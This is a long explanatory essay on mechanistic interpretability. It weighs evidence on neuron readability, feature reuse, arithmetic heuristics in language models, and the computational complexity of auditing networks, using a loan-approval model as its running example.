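These experiments used small models, mostly on tasks that the researchers had designed. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for nested features in a commercial language model. The study used a replacement model to trace how Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the output. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas, so an auditor who had verified both steps would still not have a complete account of the answer.

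The study also found reuse in arithmetic. Haiku has features for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. They are active in sums such as 36 + 59, but also in text with no explicit sum, for instance when the model predicts the year of a journal volume from its number. This is close to the kind of reuse that would make checking easier, because 6 + 9 ends in 5 in every context. The auditor would still have to check what later features do with the result in each context, and whether the addition features are active whenever they should be.

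### Arithmetic by thousands of small rules

A year earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had found much less structure in how four other language models do arithmetic (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024). When Llama3-8B gets a short prompt such as "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP neurons in the second half of the model then produce the answer. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough, or about 3,200 in total.

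The researchers classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons as following one or more simple rules. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. The model answers 158 because many such neurons each make that number slightly more probable. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

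To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that implement a given type of rule. On sums to which the rule applies, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it generally fell less on other sums. Removing neurons from several of the rules that apply to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons that implement unrelated rules. The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B at different stages of training and found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier, more systematic method.

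The ablations are good evidence that the network gets its answers mainly from the rules. The figure of 91 per cent is less reliable, because a neuron counts as following a rule if the sums that activate it overlap with the rule's sums by more than 60 per cent, and the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons. The mechanism is also not entirely shallow, since neurons that depend on only one of the two numbers often produce features for later layers to use rather than the answer itself.

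So the two studies disagree less than they first seem to. A feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is a small rule. Anthropic's researchers found that rule in many contexts, whereas Nikankin and colleagues tested only sums on their own and couldn't have seen such reuse. They did find that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, so a little over half also serve another operation. They also caution that Llama3-8B treats a number up to 1,000 as a single token, so a model that receives numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

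*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) provides further evidence against a single reusable method for addition. Sun divided sums into 64 types by how many digits each number has, from one to eight, and measured how much each connection in Gemma-2-2B matters for each type. He then grouped types that produced similar rankings of the model's roughly 79,000 connections. At the threshold he chose, the sums fell into about five families. Although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer, sums with the longer number first were in a different family from sums with the longer number second, and changing the order changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases.

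With a looser threshold, all 64 types form one family, so the model uses some of the same machinery for every sum. But an auditor who had verified the model on sums with the longer number first could not assume that the result holds when the numbers are swapped. Sun shows that the families and the drops in accuracy tend to coincide, but not that one causes the other.

### When overlap is evidence of reuse

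Studies from 2026 suggest that estimates of reuse depend heavily on what researchers count as a part. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first from attention heads and whole MLP blocks and then from individual neurons. They scored each part's importance with two automated methods.

When the parts were heads and blocks, the circuits were consistent across a task's examples. Under one scoring method, a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit consisted of parts that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Under the same method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Under the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. When the parts were neurons, the circuits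 were specific to their tasks but not consistent. Removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's, but only about 4 per cent of an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

The result for heads and blocks doesn't show that networks reuse features extensively. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without sharing any features. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90 per cent of the parts in these circuits under one of the scoring methods. The low figure for neurons doesn't show that reuse is absent either, because a network can represent one feature across many neurons. Li and Subramani's preliminary tests with learned features didn't settle how much reuse there is.

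Changing the scoring method can also alter the measured circuit more than changing the task does. When Li and Subramani applied their two scoring methods to the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. When they applied one of the methods to two different tasks, the overlap was 0.56. A report that two tasks share half of their circuit may therefore reflect the scoring method more than the model.

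Some components rank highly whatever the task, which can inflate the measured overlap between tasks. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) found this for components in a model's first layer, and suggests that they act like a constant added to every computation. One remedy is to compare the overlap with what chance would produce, as *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) does for attention heads involved in both lying and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. In a model with 1,024 heads, it would compare the top 32 heads for each behaviour, and two random sets of that size would share about one head. The shared heads also had to contribute in similar directions and pass causal tests. In the largest models, they were sufficient for the behaviour but not uniquely necessary, so an auditor who found and disabled them could not conclude that the behaviour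 was gone.

Connections between components seem to be more informative than the components themselves. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-12B, any two tasks that involve rating text share about half or more of their components, while the most important connections vary even between samples of the data. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared connections in five models across ten tasks. The models used similar circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different circuits for calculating an expression and spelling it out. Circuits for arithmetic and grammar were largely separate, even when both tasks required working out how a phrase or expression is nested.

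Models reuse circuits across different wordings of the same kind of task, but the evidence that they reuse them across different kinds of task is weaker. An auditor could therefore extend a result from numerals to number words, but not from arithmetic to grammar.

### A few nested parts or thousands of shallow ones

We can use arithmetic to compare the two kinds of inspection. A model could add numbers as children learn to, one column at a time, using a single part that adds two digits and a carry. This part has only 200 possible inputs (10 × 10 × 2). If it gives the right digit and carry for all of them, and each column passes its carry correctly to the next, the model adds numbers of any length correctly. The auditor needs to check 200 cases and the connections between columns.

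The auditor also needs the part to work the same way in every column, and Sun's results suggest that a real model may not be so uniform. She needs small errors to disappear between columns too, which they will if each column treats an internal value of 7.1 as a 7. If the part is wrong for a single case, such as 7 + 8 with a carry, every sum that contains this case in any column is at risk, but the auditor can find the fault in one place.

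In the bag of heuristics, the auditor would start with 3,200 neurons for each operation, each easy to describe from a plot of the sums that activate it. But she could not tell from 3,200 correct descriptions whether the model gets 226 − 68 right. That depends on whether the combined effect of all the neurons favours 158 over every other number, and a label such as "result between 150 and 180" doesn't show how strongly a neuron favours 158. Some neurons also stay inactive for sums that fit their rule. Nikankin and colleagues found that the sums Llama3-8B gets wrong have, on average, more applicable neurons than the sums it gets right, but that those neurons favour the correct answer slightly less strongly. An auditor who only counted the applicable neurons would therefore expect the model to do better on the sums it gets wrong.

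She would therefore have to add up the measured contributions for each of the 501,501 sums in which both numbers and the result lie between 0 and 1,000. A computer could do this, but it would be simpler to run the model on every sum and check its answers. Inspection would be more useful for sums of longer numbers, which are too numerous to test, but a bag of rules for numbers up to 1,000 proves nothing about those.

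For the claim that a model always adds correctly, the nested part is easier to check as long as its conditions hold. The comparison is different for the regulator's claim that a loan model doesn't use postcode. If the loan model were a bag of 3,200 rules that each changed the score directly, the auditor could search the list for rules, or groups of rules, that reveal the applicant's district. In a nested model, she would also have to trace the district's effect through later features.

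The shallow model has this advantage only if the list is complete and every rule has a description. In Llama3-8B, about 288 of the 3,200 neurons for each operation (9 per cent) fit none of the researchers' rules. The 3,200 are only the most important neurons, roughly 1.5 per cent of those in the layers concerned. They are enough to explain most correct sums, but a mechanism that affected only a few applicants could easily be among the neurons left out.

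## When every part is readable but the whole is not

An auditor can reuse a part's description elsewhere only if the part has one, and for years most neurons in language models seemed to have none. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that this impression was mostly mistaken. He recalls that when Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. He now thinks that people can understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters.

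Cammarata had helped persuade the field of the opposite as one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*. Some OpenAI employees greeted his change of mind as a historic moment. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The two sides disagree partly about how many neurons have a single meaning and partly about what would follow if nearly all of them did. Condition (a) matters to both questions, because a description can be accurate where the auditor examined the neuron but wrong or incomplete where the network reuses it.

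### The neuron for cats and cars

The Inception v1 neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars was the field's best-known example of polysemanticity. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The label "cats or cars" would have predicted none of these results. "V shape" is the better description because an auditor can test it on new pictures.

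The old label was not exactly false. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision of the essay makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Suppose one later neuron combines the V shape with whiskers and another combines it with wheels. The label "V shape" is correct in both cases, but the auditor has to examine the later neurons to learn that the first uses the V as evidence of a cat and the second as evidence of a car.

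Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for the way a neuron comes to detect several things. During training, a neuron that already detects one thing extends to something close to it, and then to something close to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would instead group things because they rarely occur together, so knowing one would not help an inspector guess the others.

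The two explanations predict different things when a network has too few neurons. Under superposition, it should start to use the same neurons for unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of Inception with later architectural improvements, across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. In the last layer, where he and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons, 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. This is good evidence against superposition in that image model. It doesn't settle the matter for language models, and Elhage and colleagues have shown in toy networks that superposition can occur.

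Cammarata also withdraws an older piece of evidence. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to retrieve. He now says that no later neuron retrieves it. He had to look at what uses the dog neurons to find this out, because studying what activates them could not have shown it.

Recursive generalization is a problem for auditors because a related offshoot can still be harmful. Suppose the loan model's neuron for missed payments first detected arrears, then extended to letters from debt collectors, and then to one debt collector that works in a single district. The neuron could fairly be described as having one main job and a small related offshoot, but the offshoot is also a proxy for postcode, which is what the regulator asked about. Nanda objects that the essay defines a single meaning too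 loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Whether the definition is too loose depends on what the auditor wants to show. The offshoot doesn't matter to a claim that the neuron contributes to refusals, but it does matter to a claim that the model makes no use of postcode.

### What the audits counted

The essay's most quoted figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Poles exist because neurons in recent language models are a little more complicated than the ReLU kind. Such a neuron computes

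$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the (rescaled) residual stream, $g$ and $u$ are two lists of learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. The first factor works as a gate. The second can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two ends are the neuron's poles. Each can have its own meaning. If both poles of every neuron mattered and their meanings were independent, a figure of 90 per cent for poles would leave 81 per cent of neurons with one main job at each end.

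Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and asks readers not to rely too heavily on the number. It depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. His neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also wrongly assigned unrelated jobs to this neuron because it used only the text before each activation. Many of these turned out to be places where the next word was "boat". In some small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures.

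Some neurons look incoherent only because the inspector lacks the knowledge to see the pattern. Cammarata found one in a frontier model that responded to "pr", to some Bengali, and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random characters. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. A commenter on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics finding a direction that tracks a system's entropy. She might well conclude that it had no simple meaning.

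The 90 per cent figure is not comparable with the 1.7 per cent that news reports set beside it, as the newsletter thezvi also points out. The lower figure comes from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI tried to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. That project counted neurons whose explanation captured more than half of the variance in their activations, and 5,203 out of about 307,000 passed. If a neuron's strong activations account for 40 per cent of its variance, and a description predicts those perfectly but is useless for the weak ones, the neuron fails this test but may still have one main meaning. Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL and estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Because the model is the same, the whole rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent comes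 from the different criterion and the better tools.

In a companion paper released on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neurons' activations each time the model ran, its loss rose by 2.9 per cent. The strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, therefore account for most of the model's performance. They also traced which components drive a neuron and which later components use its output, and sorted the results into groups called modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest.

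Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions were useful. A second model that received only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations, token by token, well enough to undo 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

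This is much better evidence than the audits, because a wrong description would have failed. Sorting neurons by their connections also partly addresses Nanda's complaint, since it relies less on anyone's sense of which topics are related. But random text is an easy comparison. The label "Colorado" will separate a passage about Denver from a recipe, while an auditor may need to know whether it separates Colorado from Utah. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and describe a Colorado neuron that in rare cases responds to tornadoes. The small rise in loss is also an average, so a behaviour that affects one token in 10,000 could disappear without changing it noticeably.

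Other researchers have also returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. If this result holds up, auditors could often work without a replacement model, and so wouldn't have to worry about whether it is faithful to the original.

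### From readable neurons to an understood model

Olah saw the next difficulty coming in 2024. In a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread he asked how researchers who had broken a very large model into understandable pieces would turn that into an understanding of the model as a whole. Cammarata is fairly careful about this. He argues that nothing now prevents ordinary scientific work on neurons, and marks as highly speculative the further idea that such work might be most of what interpretability needs. Some of his readers were less careful. To get from readable neurons to a verified model, an auditor needs something like the following:

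1. Almost every neuron has a short description that fits the cases in which it is strongly active.
2. The description also covers whatever weak activations and rare uses matter for her claim.
3. It stays true, and stays complete enough, wherever later parts use the neuron.
4. She has equally good descriptions of the attention heads and of the connections between parts.
5. She can work out from all of these together what the model does.
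6. So she can establish claims about the whole model.

The new evidence mostly supports the first of these. Nobody has shown the rest for a large model, and attention heads alone could make the inference fail. For example, no single description fit Merullo and colleagues' inhibition heads across two tasks.

Even if only a small share of a model's units are unexplained, a large circuit will probably contain some of them. Suppose 4 per cent of units have no explanation, and an auditor wants to explain a circuit of 50 units. If the gaps fall independently, the chance that she can explain every unit is $0.96^{50}$, or about 13 per cent. With 2 per cent unexplained, it is 36 per cent. For a mechanism like Llama3-8B's arithmetic, with 3,200 important neurons per operation, she should expect between 64 and 128 gaps at these rates.

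The unexplained units probably aren't distributed independently across circuits. If a whole circuit does something unfamiliar, its units may all be hard to read. In the extreme case, where the unexplained units make up all of 4 per cent of the circuits and none of the rest, an auditor could fully explain 96 per cent of circuits instead of 13 per cent. That would greatly help an auditor who wants to explain a particular behaviour, but not one who has to rule out a mechanism anywhere in the model, because the unread circuits are the obvious place for it to be. An auditor also may not need to know what an unexplained unit means if she can show that it has at most a tiny effect on the output.

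Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right, because Cammarata's is an estimate of how many neuron poles have a main job that somebody can name, while Hilton's concerns how much of the model's working anybody can explain. There is no agreed way to measure the latter, so Hilton's number is best read as "almost none". Chris Potts of Stanford University is harsher and, in the same report, calls the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. That was a reasonable criticism in October, but it gives too little credit to the tests that Tigges and colleagues published in November.

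### The same part in different places

The design of a transformer favours condition (a) in one respect. An MLP neuron adds the same vector $w$ to the residual stream in every context, scaled by a number whose size and sign vary. So if an auditor describes a neuron by what it adds, the description holds wherever the neuron is active, at least for its direct effect on the stream.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when a prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by those inputs, but its output does one simple job that the model reuses for unrelated facts. They found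 that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure doesn't count neurons that contribute one concept in one context and a different one in another, which is the failure an auditor relying on condition (a) has to worry about. Their finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers is more directly reassuring.

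But the effect of $w$ depends on the later parts. If a later neuron responds to "John" only when another feature is also active, the same addition to the stream has a large effect in some contexts and none in others. Cammarata seems to accept this. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them more as control flow, so that the useful question is what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. This is probably a better account of neurons, but it is less convenient for the auditor, because she can't answer that question for one neuron without knowing what flows into it and what comes after it.

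A list of active features can also omit how those features are related. Suppose a couple applies for a joint loan, and one of them has a high income while the other has missed payments. Which applicant has the high income may matter to the bank, for instance if only the first applicant would be liable for the debt. Let $h$ be the direction for high income and $m$ the direction for missed payments. If the network only adds the features that are present, it gets $h + m$ either way, and later layers cannot recover which applicant has which feature. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term relational composition for the ways networks might combine features while preserving such relations.

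One way is to apply a fixed transformation $R$, such as a rotation, to everything about the second applicant. The first couple then becomes $h + Rm$ and the second $m + Rh$. These vectors are different, so the network can tell the couples apart, but the inspector may be worse off. If she knows only the direction $m$, she will overlook $Rm$ and conclude that nobody in the first couple has missed a payment. If her tools list both directions, she has two features that deserve the same label and no sign that one is a transformed copy of the other. Unless she discovers $R$, she has to check the same concept twice. Once she does, one description covers both applicants, so the reuse could still save her work. But that description has to include a relation between features, and a catalogue of features doesn't list relations.

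The forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes the assumption that a network represents everything it uses as a combination of directions, and that each direction stands for one interpretable thing. If both parts are true, a large enough catalogue of directions completely describes the model. Either part could be false on its own. The directions could be the true building blocks of the computation and still not match any concept that people find natural. Cammarata's evidence counts against that worry for most neurons, but he is not committed to the whole assumption, since he wants researchers to study circuits and the data flowing through them as well.

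### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

Readability is weaker evidence than it appears for another reason. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still obtained features that look interpretable. People often can't tell from the usual overall scores for an autoencoder whether it has found anything the model learned in training. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a good average score doesn't establish that most of them do.

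One possible reason is that the data already contains the structure and a random network largely preserves it. Before training, the loan model's weights are random. But applicants from one town share a branch, an area code and often an employer, so even random weighted sums of these fields will tend to give them similar activations. An autoencoder could pick out the group, and an auditor could correctly label the feature "applicants from this town", even though the untrained model makes no sensible use of the town or any other information.

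*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 forum post, turns this into a general objection. A method that looks only at activations may find the features that best summarise them, which may not be the features the model computes with. The auditor might therefore accuse the bank of using a proxy that the model doesn't use. Or she might find several neat features, take them for the mechanism, and miss the combination that later layers use.

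The remedy is to check effects as well as labels, by ablating a feature or tracing what uses it. This is easier for neurons than for learned features, because neurons are parts of the original network and their output weights can be read directly. Tigges and colleagues' ablations and modes are tests of this kind, so the result for random transformers counts less against their work than against a bare list of labels. It still counts somewhat against the essay's headline figures, to the extent that they depend on whether the examples that most strongly activate a neuron appear to have something in common.

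### Harmless parts that do harm together

Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were correct. He suggests, in a deliberately silly example, that a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. An inspector who checked the neurons one by one would pass both, because neither description is alarming.

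A thousand features form 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples, and the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs. Most of these combinations can't matter, because nothing in the network responds to their members together, so an auditor who knows the connections can ignore them. If a later neuron does respond to pointed objects and socks together, that neuron is also on her list, and its description should mention both. A full set of correct descriptions would therefore expose many harmful combinations without anyone searching through pairs.

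It wouldn't expose them all, because effects can also add up. Suppose the loan model refuses anyone whose score falls to −1 or below. Working at a certain factory, banking at a certain branch and having a certain area code each take 0.4 off the score. Any two of these lower a score of 0 to −0.8, and the applicant gets the loan. All three lower it to −1.2, and the only people who have all three live in one district. The model therefore refuses applicants from that district, although no neuron represents the district or the combination.

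A weighted sum can do the same thing, so nested reuse isn't the cause. But in a weighted sum, the auditor can read the three numbers and add them. In a nested network, the open paths to the score vary with the input, so she has to work out each 0.4 for each kind of applicant. Mondorf and colleagues' merged circuits are a small real example of parts that do more together than separately.

Cammarata responds to doubts about scale by arguing that interpretability gets easier as it progresses, because each explanation constrains the ones around it, as in a crossword. Bigger models also help, because their neurons respond to a narrower range of things and are easier to recognise. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about, since a concept like deception probably consists of many smaller pieces that make sense only in context.

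Reuse can help inspection, because every later neuron that uses a feature is another chance to catch a mistake in the feature's description. Suppose a wrong label has a one in four chance of making sense in any one place where the network uses the feature. If there are ten such places, and they are independent, the label has less than a one in a million chance of making sense in all of them.

Incomplete labels are much harder to catch in this way. "Missed payments" is right for nearly every applicant, so it might have a 90 per cent chance of making sense in each place even if the neuron also responds to one debt collector. It would then pass all ten checks about 35 per cent of the time. The checks are also unlikely to be independent if the same automated tool wrote all the labels and tends to make the same kind of mistake. Checking whether the labels fit together doesn't help with the applicants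 from the factory. The labels for employer, branch and area code are all correct and consistent with those around them, so no inconsistency would lead the auditor to the district.

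## How much computation checking a nested model can require

Condition (c) fails for the loan model that refuses the factory's employees, because the claim doesn't split along the model's parts. An auditor may then have to check the claim on whole applications. If an application consists of 60 yes-or-no answers, there are $2^{60}$ possible applications, and a computer testing a billion per second would need more than 36 years to test them all. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies when a faster method can exist.

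### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, here the size of the model's description. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Trying every application is much slower, because each additional yes-or-no answer doubles the number of steps.

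NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does the applicant's district ever change the decision?" is in NP, because two applications that differ only in the district and get different decisions prove that the answer is yes. Finding such a pair may still take very long. The regulator claims that no such pair exists. Checking that claim is a problem in coNP, the class for which every "no" has such a proof. Nobody knows a general way to give short proofs of claims like the regulator's, and most researchers believe there isn't one.

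It is harder still to determine whether some set of three answers guarantees refusal, whatever the rest of the application contains. This question belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even if somebody proposes three answers, the auditor has to check that every way of completing the application leads to refusal. Researchers believe that counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are and form the class #P, are even harder.

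A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. Nearly everyone in the field assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved it. The hardness results below depend on this assumption or similar ones.

### Three questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied these classes to three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A perceptron is a weighted sum with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a ReLU network with hidden layers. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that separate branches may lead into the same node. The researchers asked how few inputs must change to flip a given decision, how small a set of inputs can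 guarantee that decision, and how many ways of completing a partly filled-in input lead to a "yes". They also considered an easier version of the second question, in which the set is given and the task is to check whether it guarantees the decision.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the decision | P | P | NP-complete |
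| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision | NP-complete | P | Complete for the second level |
| Whether a proposed set guarantees the decision | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions with a "yes" | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A small perceptron shows why it is easy to find the fewest answers that must change to reverse a decision based on a weighted sum. Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a high income and 2 for being an existing customer, subtracts 4 for missed payments and 3 for another loan, and approves anyone with at least 1 point. An existing customer with a high income, no missed payments and no other loan has 7 points. Changing one of her answers lowers her score by the same amount whatever her other answers are, so an auditor can start with the change that lowers it most. Without the high income, she still has 2 points and gets the loan. With missed payments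 as well, she has −2 and doesn't. No single change removes more than 5 points, so two changes are the minimum.

The same ranking answers the second question. If income and missed payments stay fixed, the total can't fall below 2 whatever the other two answers are, so these two inputs guarantee approval. Neither input is enough alone. But the ranking doesn't help with counting. If only the high income is fixed, the auditor goes through all eight completions and finds that six lead to approval. For perceptrons, she can count quickly when the weights are small whole numbers and approximate the count when they aren't. Barceló and colleagues show that neither shortcut works in general for networks with hidden layers.

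### Why the ranking fails with a hidden layer

Suppose instead that a network approves a loan only if the applicant has at least one document from each of six pairs: passport or payslip, passport or tax return, passport or bank statement, payslip or employer's letter, tax return or accountant's letter, and bank statement or landlord's letter. One hidden layer is enough for this rule. For each pair, a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - u - v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are 1 for a document the applicant has and 0 for one that is missing. The unit is 1 if both documents are missing and 0 otherwise, and the network approves the loan if all six units are 0.

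An applicant with no documents can meet all six requirements with the payslip, the tax return and the bank statement. An auditor who ranks the documents would start with the passport, because it meets the most requirements. The applicant would then need one more document for each of the three remaining requirements, or four documents in total. The passport has no fixed place in a ranking because it meets three requirements for an applicant with no documents but adds nothing for one who already has the payslip, tax return and bank statement.

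With many documents and requirements, this is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem that Barceló and colleagues use in their proof. The difficulty comes from fan-out, meaning that one document can count towards several requirements. If each document counted towards only one, the answer would be the number of requirements. The network has only one hidden layer, so depth isn't the cause.

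Yet sharing doesn't always make questions hard. In a decision diagram, many branches can lead into the same node, and an algorithm can answer two of the three questions by calculating only one number per node. To count completions, for example, it starts at the bottom and works out for each node what share of the remaining possibilities ends in a "yes". A "free" diagram never tests the same input twice along one route, so what happens below a node doesn't depend on how the applicant got there. The auditor can therefore reuse a node's number for every route that reaches it. Condition (a) holds exactly, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of routes.

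### Whether depth makes it worse

The question about flipping a decision is already NP-complete for networks with a few layers, so the usual complexity classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterised complexity, which treats one quantity as small, in this case the number of changes $k$. For some NP-complete problems, the work grows exponentially only in $k$. The document problem, for example, takes about $2^k$ steps times the size of the network, so it is manageable when a few documents are enough, even if there are many in total. Researchers believe that other problems have no such algorithm, and they arrange these in a hierarchy of increasing difficulty.

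Barceló and colleagues proved that flipping a decision is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, assuming that the levels of one such hierarchy of complexity classes are distinct. The proof requires weights with few digits, and it doesn't separate 6 layers from, say, 12. The result concerns depth, so it doesn't show that a deep network with shared features is harder to check than an equally deep one without them.

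A more serious limitation of the table above, for the comparison with simpler mechanisms, is that it compares kinds of model rather than two models that do the same job. No perceptron can compute the document rule. A lookup table can, and an algorithm can answer all the questions in a number of steps bounded by a power of the lookup table's size, but that size doubles with every additional document.

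### Searching for circuits

Barceló and colleagues asked questions about a model's inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about the neurons inside a multilayer perceptron. They distinguished circuits that must work on a few known inputs from circuits that must work on every possible input.

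| Question about a network's neurons | On known inputs | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Do some $k$ or fewer neurons give the same output on their own? | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Can ablating $k$ or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching $k$ or fewer neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some $k$ or fewer neurons overlap with every circuit that is sufficient for the output? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
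| Does the output stay the same whichever $k$ neurons of a given group one ablates? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of examples but not to another? | P | Open |
| Which circuit gives the same output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | P | Open |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The first five questions stay hard even if the network has few layers and small weights and the auditor considers only small circuits. The fifth, however, becomes manageable when the given group of neurons is small. For the first four, it is also hard to find an answer whose size is guaranteed to be close to the smallest possible. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that keeping models shallow doesn't remove the difficulty, which is evidence against attributing it to nesting over many layers.

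The last question in the table takes little computation to answer because the circuit needs only one neuron whose removal breaks it. Suppose a network has a million neurons in some fixed order, and it gives the right output with none removed but not with all removed. The auditor removes the first half and runs the network. If the output is still right, she next tries removing the first three quarters, and otherwise only the first quarter. Each test halves the range left to search, so after about 20 tests she has a circuit that works and a neuron whose removal breaks it. The circuit may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that contribute nothing to the output.

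Common automated methods remove components one at a time, restoring any whose removal changes the model's behaviour by more than a little. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because these methods run in polynomial time, they are unlikely to solve the computationally hard circuit-finding problems and probably find circuits that meet weaker conditions. This could explain why a circuit that matches the model on test data often fails on other inputs or is larger than necessary.

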